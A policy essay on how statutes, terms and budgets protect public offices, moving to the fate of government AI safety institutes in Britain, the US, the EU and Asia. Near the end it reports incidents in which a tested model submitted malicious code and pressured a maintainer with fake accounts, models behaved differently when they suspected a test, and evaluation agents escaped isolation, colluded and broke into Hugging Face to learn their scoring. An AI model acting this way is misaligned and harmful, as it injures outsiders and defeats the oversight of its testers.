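| Founding statute | Closing the office by order | Leave posts vacant, move the staff, or cut whatever the law does not mention |
| Fixed term for the head | Replacing the head after an election | Wait for the term to end, then appoint a stand-in or nobody |
| Removal only for cause | Dismissing the head over a disagreement | Allege misconduct, or persuade a court to strike down the rule |
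| Board balanced by party | Filling every seat with supporters | Leave the other party's seats empty |
| Protected budget | Cutting the money in a yearly vote | Decline to spend it |
| Duty to publish | Shelving an unwelcome report | Delay it, classify it, or leave too few people to write it |
| Constitutional clause | Abolition by an ordinary majority | Win a larger majority, or starve the office |

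A law that creates an office protects only the functions and resources it specifies. In 1983 Congress created an office in the Pentagon to check independently whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. A defence secretary cannot abolish it alone. But in a memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Defence Secretary Hegseth ordered it to drop every function the law did not require and to perform its "core statutory function" with 30 civilian staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Writing an office's main tasks and minimum staff into the act makes such cuts harder, but the act may not suit the work ten years later.

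The same office has a strong duty to publish. If its report is classified or otherwise restricted, the director must give Congress an unrestricted version at the same time. The Office of Senator Warren (2026) argued in an August letter that the Pentagon had understood this requirement for over 40 years. Outsiders can police this duty more easily than most, because a missing report is easier to notice than an overworked staff examining fewer weapons.

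Fixed terms and party balance both depend on somebody making appointments. A typical US law allows no more than three of a commission's five members to belong to one party, but it does not require the president to appoint anyone from the other party. To keep posts filled, a law can let members stay until their successors arrive and can promote a career deputy, with full powers, to any post left vacant for more than, say, 90 days.

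An office's own head can undermine its protected budget. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, the central bank, so that Congress cannot underfund it in the yearly budget. In February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, who wanted to shrink the bureau, declined to request the next instalment.

Presidents can also withhold money that Congress has approved until it expires. US law lets a president withhold funds for 45 days while Congress considers a request to cancel them. In August 2025 President Trump made such a request for $4.9 billion of foreign aid, so late in the budget year that the money would expire before the 45 days were over. The Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding most of it. Money with no expiry date is safer, because a delay does not cancel it.

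A constitutional clause is the hardest protection to remove, but Hungary's ruling party had the two-thirds majority needed to downgrade the ombudsman. A constitution can also protect future generations without naming an office. Germany's constitution requires the state to protect the natural foundations of life for them, and in 2021 the constitutional court relied partly on this clause when it ruled that the climate law left too much of the burden of cutting emissions until after 2030. Parliament tightened the law within months. Courts can make such rulings even where no such office exists, but only if somebody sues.

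### Two Australian climate bodies

Australia is an unusually close test of what a statute adds, because one government tried to close two climate bodies at almost the same time and only one was created by statute. Julia Gillard's Labor government set up the Climate Commission by executive decision in February 2011 to inform the public about climate change. Later that year parliament passed an act creating the Climate Change Authority to advise on emissions targets and review climate programmes.

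Tony Abbott's conservative government took office in Australia on 18 September 2013. The next morning, the environment minister told Tim Flannery, chief commissioner of the Climate Commission, that the commission was closed (Davis, 2013, *Climate Commission abolished by Abbott*). Parliament did not have to vote on this. *New Australian PM abolishes climate watchdog* (2013) reported that the closure was part of a plan to streamline the bureaucracy.

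Abbott needed both houses of parliament to agree to close the authority. The government's bill would have put the minister in charge of the authority's reviews, and Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest no. 25 2013–14* warned that this might make climate policy seem less transparent. Labor and the Greens defeated the bill in the Senate on 3 March 2014, according to The New Daily's *Abbott stifled as senate blocks bill to scrap climate authority* (2014). The government tried again, but Parliament of Australia's *Climate Change Authority (Abolition) Bill 2013 [No. 2]* is now officially listed as "Not Proceeding".

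The statute meant that the government had to win a vote to abolish the authority, but it did not determine the result. Australia's carbon price was also set by an act of parliament, and the Senate voted to repeal it in July 2014. The authority survived because the businessman Clive Palmer, whose small party held decisive votes, wanted to scrap the carbon price but keep the authority. If he had also wanted to abolish the authority, this pair of cases would look like evidence that statutes do not matter much.

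The two bodies also did different work. Flannery's team informed the public, which a charity can do, and it restarted as the privately funded Climate Council within days. The authority carried out reviews that the law assigned to a public body. No charity could take those over, so senators who valued them had a reason to keep the authority.

The government could still make the authority very small, and its staff fell to about ten. Its chair, the former central bank governor Bernie Fraser, resigned in 2015, and several other members left in 2017. In 2015 the authority recommended cutting emissions to 40% to 60% below 2000 levels by 2030, but the government chose 26% to 28% below 2005 levels. During these years the authority survived formally, survived only weakly as a working body, and had little visible influence on targets.

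The authority recovered after Labor won the 2022 election. A new climate act required the minister to seek its advice on targets, and its budget and staff grew. In September 2025 it recommended cutting emissions by 62% to 70% from the 2005 level by 2035, and the government adopted that range. The old statute probably contributed only modestly to this recovery, because a government able to pass a new climate act could have founded a new adviser in the same bill. Keeping the existing authority perhaps saved a year or two of setup.

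### American offices concerned with catastrophe

Four US offices show how different kinds of legal basis held up under one administration.

| Office | Legal basis | What happened | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Council health-security unit | The president's decision | Merged away in 2018, restored in 2021, empty by July 2025 | One biosecurity specialist |
| White House pandemic office | Act of Congress, 2022 | Last staff left by the end of June 2025 | One official since July |
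| Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment | Pentagon directive, and a section in a 2014 act | Closed by memo in March 2025 | Open again, at a lower rank |
| Chemical Safety Board | Act of Congress, 1990 | The White House repeatedly asked Congress to end its funding | Working, but short of members |

The first two have overlapping tasks, so they make another pair to compare. Here the statute made much less difference than in Australia. After the West African Ebola epidemic, President Obama's staff created a health-security unit in the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and security policy. In 2018, President Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, merged the unit into another directorate. After Covid-19, Congress wanted a pandemic office that a reorganisation could not remove, and in 2022 it passed a law requiring the White House to have one.

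Time reported that the pandemic office had 18 staff by January 2025 and was about to lose more than half of them in the change of administration. A former leader of the office wrote in Think Global Health that the new administration inherited six staff, all of whom had left by the end of June. Gerald Parker, who ran the National Security Council's biosecurity office, resigned in July, which left both offices empty. Some news reports describe Parker as the pandemic office's director, but the former leader says he was never appointed to that job.

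The pandemic office stayed empty for about a year. In July 2026, during a large Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, the administration borrowed Sara Brenner from the health department to lead it and put another specialist, Rachel Idowu, on the National Security Council. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* quotes a former official saying that nobody could run the office "as an army of one". The White House replied that three of its policy councils were handling preparedness together. That may be true, but a government-wide policy on dangerous pathogen research was long overdue, and another former official blamed the delay on turnover among the people responsible.

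The law required an office, but nobody was well placed to enforce it. American courts hear only people who can show a concrete injury to themselves, and the lack of a coordinator injures no particular person until a pandemic arrives. Congress could have held up something the president wanted to press for compliance, but it did not. The law did ensure that a post existed, which the administration could fill quickly when it felt the need.

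The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment compared American military power with that of rivals and looked decades ahead. It had about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. In a memo of 13 March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reassigned all the employees and cancelled related contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025). He did this even though the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2015* (U.S. Congress, 2014) has a section on the office.

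Hegseth brought the office back in October 2025 with a smaller budget. In July 2026, the Department of Defense (2026) still listed it as disestablished "by administrative action" and did not mention its return.

The Chemical Safety Board has survived best. According to TribLive, it investigates industrial accidents with just over 40 employees and about $14 million a year, and companies tend to follow its recommendations even though it cannot enforce them. By early 2026, the White House under Trump had asked Congress to eliminate the board in five budgets, and Congress had refused every time, Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding* reported. In one of those years, even the board's own budget document requested no money, but experts quoted in Environmental Health News' *White House proposal would shut down the nation’s top chemical safety agency*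 attributed that wording to the White House. The House passed the bill that included the board's funding by 397 votes to 28.

The statute cannot explain this, because Congress could have let the money run out, as it did with the Office of Technology Assessment. The board had an ally in the main association of chemical companies, which lobbied the White House and Congress to keep it and called its reports a valuable resource, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts*. The board also gets regular chances to show that it is useful. In late May 2026 it sent a team to a paper mill in Longview, Washington, where a chemical tank had ruptured and killed 11 people, OPB (2026) reported. At the time, the White House was again proposing to end the board's funding. The pandemic office has no comparable industry support, and when it succeeds,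 the public usually doesn't hear about the outbreak.

Appointments are the board's weak point. The law provides for five members, each confirmed by the Senate to a five-year term, but by early 2026 only two remained, too few for a quorum. Both joined in early 2022, so their terms should end in early 2027. If the president nominates nobody, the board could then have funding and investigators but no members.

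### The Supreme Court and independent commissions

For 90 years Congress protected many regulators by putting a commission in charge and letting the president remove its members only for cause, which usually meant inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court approved this in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. The court overruled that decision, six to three, in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026.

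The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the court's reasoning. The Constitution gives "the executive power" to a single president, so anyone who uses part of that power must answer to the president. In the majority's view, this means the president must be able to dismiss them at will. The court held that the trade commission performs executive acts when it makes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies.

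The ruling directly concerns one commission, but dozens of others have similar protections that now look unsafe. Trump had already dismissed Democratic members of agencies that deal with workplace discrimination and dangerous products, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). On the same day as the ruling, in *Trump v. Cook*, the court upheld the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition". The dissenting justices asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt. A new office has no such tradition, so its founder should not expect it to qualify for the same exception.

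An office that only tests, investigates and advises has a better argument for keeping its legal protection. The court said that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out Congress's instructions against private parties, which a purely advisory body arguably does not do. But the court declined to define the limits of executive power, and it overruled whatever else might remain of the 1935 decision. At best, then, an American office might keep its protection as long as it cannot compel anyone, but lose it if it gains the power to block a dangerous product.

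Congress can still create commissions, require Senate consent to appointments and set voting rules. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring quorums and supermajorities. For example, if a five-member commission needed four votes to act, a president's three allies would have to persuade at least one member of the other party.

These rules restrain a president who wants to use an agency, but they can help one who wants it to do nothing. If the president dismissed the two minority members and left their seats empty, the remaining three could never reach the required four votes. An office meant to give warnings instead needs a rule that lets a single remaining member, or the senior career official, publish a finding or open an investigation.

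An office can also belong to Congress, so that the president cannot dismiss its staff. The head of the Government Accountability Office serves for 15 years, and only Congress can remove them. But such an office cannot enforce the law, and its budget depends on Congress's goodwill.

### A law that created a duty but no office

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, passed in December 2022 as part of a defence bill, took a different approach. It made the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) responsible for a series of tasks:

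1. Assess the risk of global catastrophes over the next 30 years, including pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and new technologies.
2. Report to Congress within a year, and every ten years after that.
3. Within 180 days of the first report, add a strategy for keeping the population alive and safe to the government's emergency plans.
4. Test the strategy in an exercise within another year.

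The research organisation RAND prepared the first part, the assessment, for the department and published it in October 2024, about ten months after the deadline. The assessment covered AI as one of six threats. On that timetable, the strategy was due around the end of April 2025 and the exercise a year later. FEMA does not appear to have published the strategy or the results of an exercise, but it may still have done the work, because emergency plans are sometimes confidential.

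The assessment was easier to complete than the strategy because the department could commission it from outside. A strategy needs many departments to agree on who does what, and the act created no office whose main task was to secure that agreement. The act also gave Congress little to check in the ten years between reports. Ten years is far too long for AI, because an assessment can go out of date within months.

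### The case against strong protection

The democratic objection to strong guardians also applies to strong legal protection, and the judges in the *Slaughter* majority would share it. If a protected office wrongly judges a technology to be safe or dangerous, an elected government may have to live with the mistake for years.

A protected office can also drift without anyone noticing. Andrew Marshall led the Office of Net Assessment for 41 years, under presidents of both parties. The New York Times (2025) reported that the office's work sometimes produced no tangible or immediate results for the military, and one former official wrote that some of its secret studies had only one or two readers. *Pete Hegseth shutters Pentagon office that helped military leaders plan* (Lubin, 2025) reports that Senator Charles Grassley accused it of wasting money. CNAS, by contrast, credits the office with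 recognising China as a future rival decades before most of Washington did. Both sides could be right, because one impressive forecast does not show that four decades of studies were worth their cost, and secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge the rest.

Protection can also weaken an office politically. Staff who never have to defend their budget have less reason to cultivate allies who would. The Chemical Safety Board has repeatedly had to win its funding, and it had industry and a large majority of the House on its side when it needed them. Its work may have been more popular from the start, so the comparison is only suggestive. The Swedish research on reorganisations found that insulation can also provoke attacks.

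Legislators may be unwilling to give an office any power unless it is protected. In his concurring opinion in *Slaughter*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Congress might never have given the commissions such broad authority if they had not been independent of the president. If so, legislators may now give new regulators less power.

Most of these objections apply to protections that stop an elected majority from closing or correcting an office. They are much weaker against rules that only stop a government from closing an office quietly. A deputy who takes over automatically, funding that does not expire and a duty to report vacancies to Congress would all have made it harder to leave the pandemic office empty for a year, but Congress could still have voted to abolish it. A founder could add an independent review every five years to catch drift, provided that the office stays open if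 the legislature does nothing after the review.

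## What has happened to government AI safety institutes

Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes in November 2023, the same week Britain hosted an international summit on AI risk at Bletchley Park. Both were to test advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Neither was created by statute, and neither could demand access to a model or stop its release. Three years later, the British prime minister quotes his institute's warnings to members of parliament, while the American office has no permanent head and no longer publishes its evaluations.

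The two offices are useful to compare because they started so alike, but most of the leading AI companies are American, so the two governments have different reasons to be strict or lenient.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Current name | AI Security Institute | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence |
| Parent | Cabinet Office | Standards agency in the Commerce Department |
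| Statute of its own | None | None, but a House committee has approved a bill |
| Yearly budget | Roughly $80–90 million before an increase in October 2026 | $10 million from Congress |
| Staff | More than three times the American number | A small technical team |
| Access to models | Voluntary, interrupted in September 2026 | Voluntary |
| Publications in 2026 | Findings on models and an investigation of its own incident | No evaluations since June |
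| Leadership | Two directors and a vice-chair | An acting head since July |

Estimates of the funding gap between the American centre and the British institute differ because one includes a loan. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the American centre's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, for a total of $15 million, and puts the British institute's funding at almost six times that. Both estimates imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

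### The American centre under three names

President Joe Biden's administration put the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a research agency that develops measurements and technical standards and regulates almost nothing. Companies had little reason to fear NIST, which helped when the institute had to ask for access to their models. According to EA Crux Project's *US AISI*, OpenAI and Anthropic signed formal access agreements in August 2024, and the American and British institutes published their first joint evaluation, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that November. But the institute's director answered to the head of NIST, who answered to the commerce secretary, so an urgent warning had to pass through both of them to reach the president.

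Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. The US AI Safety Institute remained, but in June it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick called the new centre "pro-innovation" and gave it extra tasks, including assessing foreign models and opposing foreign rules that burden American companies. It would still test American models for national security risks.

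*Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a shift in emphasis from safety to standards and innovation. But two of Transformer's sources said the centre had kept testing models and doing research much as it had under Biden. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, was still its head of AI safety. The staff's daily work seems to have changed less than the centre's name and official purpose.

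The US institute's leadership trouble began in April 2026, when the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director. Within days, the department replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that the department changed its mind while Burns was still completing onboarding, and that an official said only that it had decided to move in a different direction. Transformer reports that the White House removed Burns after four days, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. Neither account mentions any complaint about Burns's competence.

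Fall resigned in July after about three months. According to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, a department official said that Fall's appointment had always been interim, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head and had reportedly begun assessing candidates before the resignation. When the Associated Press published its report on 8 November, almost 16 weeks after the resignation, the centre still had no permanent director. The interim appointment explains why Fall left, but it should also have made a long vacancy easier to avoid.

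The centre also disappeared from public view. In May the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation. Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. In August members of Congress began asking why. The centre could presumably have published summaries, since the British institute published general findings about Anthropic's Mythos model that spring. There can be a good reason to keep the details secret, because a detailed account of how a model attacks computer systems might help attackers.

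The office got its third name after a September order required federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It still has staff, money and a testing programme, so it exists as more than a formality, but the long vacancy and the missing reports are warning signs.

### A bill to put the centre into law

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wants to establish the centre in law. The House Science Committee approved his bill unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would rename the centre again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Congress would still have to provide the authorised money in its budgets.

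Obernolte himself called $20 million insufficient. He proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million but withdrew it, along with another that would have removed a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire. Transformer attributes the low figure to a House rule that stops a bill from authorising more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, in this case $20 million.

A statute on these terms would make the centre harder to abolish, but companies could still refuse to submit their models and officials could still ignore the results. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that the centre could do work similar to what it does now, "but maybe a little bit better". The bill also calls for a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. Some legislators have considered moving it to the departments of Energy, State or War, partly because NIST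 is part of the Commerce Department, whose main job is to promote growth, which can conflict with safety.

Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan have also drafted a broader bill. It would authorise $100 million and have the centre license private organisations to audit AI developers. A developer would need a licensed auditor but could ignore the auditor's recommendations. The draft would override many state laws on AI, and because most Democrats objected to that, it has almost no chance of passing in this Congress.

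The committee vote is the latest recorded action on the narrower bill. Like the bill to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Its supporters have at least one powerful ally in OpenAI, which has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, though this has not yet led to a larger budget. OpenAI may sincerely want a competent tester, or it may prefer a voluntary one to a regulator.

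### The British institute and the prime minister

The British institute began as a taskforce with £100 million and direct access to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. He appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead it in June 2023, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. *Britain can't ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) reports that insiders describe the institute as "a start-up in the government". It offered some technical staff up to about £145,000 a year, far more than most civil servants earn, and hired researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Those companies pay much more, so the institute also relies on people who want to do this work in government.

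In February 2025 the Labour government renamed the UK AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It also announced a partnership with the defence ministry's research laboratory. The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* criticised this as a turn towards military and national security uses of AI. But the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote in a letter about the change that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. Britain and the United States both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names that year, but the British institute kept catastrophic risk near the centre of its work.

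The institute has survived a change of governing party in 2024 and a change of prime minister in 2026. The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, dissolved the science department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office. Four months later, the institute's website still described it as part of the old department. A former chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director in September 2025, and Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell now run it.

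Some of the AI Security Institute's staff also advise ministers directly. Jade Leung was the prime minister's AI adviser while serving as the institute's chief technology officer. In September 2026 Leung became both the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the prime minister's new AI taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

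These personal links partly make up for the lack of a statute. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Two years later, Ritchie complained in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the government had still not delivered it. The institute cannot order a company to do anything, and a prime minister who lost interest could close it as quickly as Burnham closed the science department.

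### Access that others can withdraw

In September 2026 Anthropic released a new model, Mythos 5.1, without first offering it to the British institute for testing. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic had never before left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Other companies were still cooperating, and the government pointed out that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only the week before (Press Association, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, AJ Bell).

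Later that month the White House asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until the US government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An American official gave the reason, "Because they're American companies", and said the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. That aim is reasonable, but the request left a close ally waiting for permission to examine models that might soon be used against its hospitals and banks.

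On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its early access to AI models after all. Narayan, who had reportedly lobbied for the reversal, was asked whether it would last and replied, "When you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Dacombe describes the arrangement as patronage that depends on American companies and, increasingly, on the American government. The institute's money and skilled staff help it make good use of a model but do not entitle it to access.

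### What the institute's warnings achieved

In April 2026 the institute reported that Mythos was substantially better at attacking computer systems than any model it had tested before. Ministers wrote an open letter to business leaders about such threats in the same month, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). They might have written the letter without the institute's report, because Anthropic had already announced what the model could do. The institute provided a second assessment from people with no commercial interest in the model.

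The British institute's work with developers has left clearer evidence. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Anthropic released Mythos and Fable, both companies published lists of weaknesses that outside testers had found. Transformer counted several in each list that the British institute had found and none that the American centre had. An outsider can trace a weakness that a named tester found before release, although this does not prove that the company would have missed it on its own.

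The institute's most prominent intervention was a four-page letter to the prime minister at the end of November. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but stressed their uncertainty. They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

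Burnham quoted the letter to a committee of senior MPs the next day and asked the institute to publish it. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and plans for an international agreement during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, according to the Prime Minister's Office (*We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The institute was to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting.

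This is strong evidence that the institute has the prime minister's attention, but weaker evidence that its letter changed a decision. Burnham had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend. The previous week, an attack that officials suspected was AI-assisted had forced the work and pensions ministry to take services offline. Governments do not usually plan a cabinet committee overnight, so earlier private advice may have mattered more than the letter. The principles Burnham proposed do not yet bind any company.

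In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute. At $1.30 to the pound, that is $156 million, more than 15 times the American centre's annual appropriation.

The institute has given less attention to parliament than to the prime minister. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) asked for a meeting in July and complained in September that the institute had taken almost two months to confirm it. The delay was a minor discourtesy, but an office with no statutory basis and one very important user may need supporters in parliament when that user leaves.

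In December the institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which reported that advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning. If that continues, an office that tests models will need more expertise to learn as much as it does now.

### The test that affected a real software project

In July 2026, one of the institute's tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went wrong. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute found that this caused no harm. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

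The institute then replayed the scenario and published the results in October, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, even though, when asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they might behave worse when they do not suspect a test.

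A critic could reasonably say that an office meant to protect the public had exposed a stranger to a dangerous model, though a defender could reply that the public learned of the behaviour because a government tester looked for it and published what it found, including its own mistake. The US Atomic Energy Commission, by contrast, kept its worst accident estimates from the public for years.

The incident does not seem to have damaged the institute's standing with ministers. The government secured the institute's access to new models and increased its budget in the same month it published its investigation, and Burnham relied on its advice in November. Journalists were less certain, and in October Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. Those calls came from concern about AI in general, so it is hard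 to tell how much the failed test added to them.

### What the Hugging Face break-in did for the American centre

A larger incident that month gave the US government a reason to strengthen its testing office. OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

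At about the same time, Bullock predicted that a frightening event might create "a lot of interest in suddenly beefing up CAISI", as the American centre was then called. The interest came, but the centre benefited little from it. Its director resigned that month, and the public had to rely on METR for an independent account because the administration had stopped the centre's publications in June.

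The main response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that Trump and leading AI companies signed on 29 September. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and by early November the administration had not said how it would check that they kept their promises, the Associated Press reported.

CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported that Trump announced the force on 4 October, the week after he met the company leaders. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) says the force coordinates federal AI policy and the government's dealings with industry.

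The accord also gave companies part of a job that legislators had planned for the centre. Under the draft by Obernolte and Trahan, the centre would license the auditors who check AI developers. On 3 December the White House said that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). The centre could still help to write the standards that auditors apply, but it does not decide who may be an auditor.

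Senior officials had stopped relying on the centre before these events. Earlier in 2026 its parent, the Commerce Department, used export controls to block Mythos and Fable. The centre had apparently tested the model only days before, but Transformer found that the decision to block access, and the later one to restore it, came mainly from a struggle among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chief of Staff Susie Wiles.

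The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was also competing for control. According to Horizon Launchpad's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, his office reportedly wrote much of the executive order that asks companies to submit new models for voluntary review. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described a worsening clash between Cairncross and Bessent, and reported that the departure of one of Cairncross's senior advisers would leave the administration with even less technical expertise. Despite this shortage, officials did not turn to the office that had the expertise.

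In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. An informal arrangement makes that harder to detect, because there may be no record of who asked for a change.

Others think the move could make the centre more prominent and perhaps bring it more money. This is plausible, because decision-makers in the dispute over Mythos barely used the evidence the centre had produced. Staff who speak to the White House every week would at least have a chance to explain their results.

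The centre could gain influence while losing independence. A permanent director, a larger budget and a return to publishing would suggest that the White House wanted a stronger testing office, but there was no public sign of any of these by early December. On present evidence, the July shock led to a new voluntary agreement and a new coordinating body, while the centre gained at most a closer connection to the president's staff.

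Britain responded differently to the same shock. A letter published by UK Parliament asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the break-in, or whether they would consider legal requirements. Ministers have not introduced such requirements, but they have given the institute more money and work. Britain also has a new taskforce and a new cabinet committee. Leung belongs to both the institute and the taskforce, which gives the taskforce a reason to use the institute's findings.

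Support from the prime minister probably explains much of the difference between the British institute and the American centre. Britain also has fewer large AI companies to offend, and its institute already had the staff to take on more work. The American centre was so small that the White House may have doubted it could handle more work, although that is as much a reason to enlarge it as to bypass it.

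### The European office with legal powers

The European Union gave its office enforcement powers. The European Commission set up the AI Office in 2024, and the EU's AI Act, passed that year, put it in charge of supervising companies that make general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

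The Act allowed enforcement of these duties to begin on 2 August 2026. The office can demand documents and evaluate a model, either itself or through outside experts. The Commission can require a company to reduce a risk, and can restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Even the office's voluntary arrangements put more pressure on companies than the British ones do. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a code of practice that explains how to comply with the Act, while Meta refused. A company that rejects the code still has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act, whereas refusing to work with the British institute has no legal consequence.

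The AI Office's legal powers would not have solved every problem the British had, though. The Act covers models that companies put on the European market. Anthropic had made Mythos 5.1 available only to a set of American organisations, so the AI Office probably could not have demanded it in September either. A legal right to test is most useful when a company wants customers in the country that grants it.

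The AI Office is part of the Commission department that also promotes European AI, so it faces some of the same pressure as a ministry that both promotes and regulates a technology. Its legal basis is firm, because the Commission cannot change the Act without the European Parliament and the member states. When the Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay some of the Act's other rules, it left the office's powers over general-purpose models in place. But four months of enforcement is too short a time to judge whether the Commission would restrict a popular American model and risk a dispute with Washington.

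### Japan, South Korea and the international network

Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside a public agency for information technology. The institute mainly writes guidance on testing and helps ministries coordinate. Japan's 2025 AI law relies on cooperation and contains no penalties, so the institute has little to quarrel with developers about. Like Finland's parliamentary committee, it gives people little reason to attack it.

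South Korea's institute has faced a harder political test. It opened inside a public electronics research institute in November 2024, days before President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. Parliament impeached Yoon, and the opposition won the presidency in June 2025, but the institute stayed open. It was probably an unattractive target because it did scientific work inside a research body, and the new government had far larger matters to settle. A law in force since January 2026 also provides for such an institute, which gives it a firmer legal footing than its British or American counterpart.

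Governments agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to link these offices in an international network. The network's ten founding members included Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan and South Korea. Members have run joint tests, which help to reveal when two institutes get different results from the same model because they question it in different languages or score its answers differently. Joint testing also saves small institutes from inventing every method themselves.

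The United States was the network's first chair. In late 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. The new name, like the new names of the British and American offices, leaves out the word "safety".

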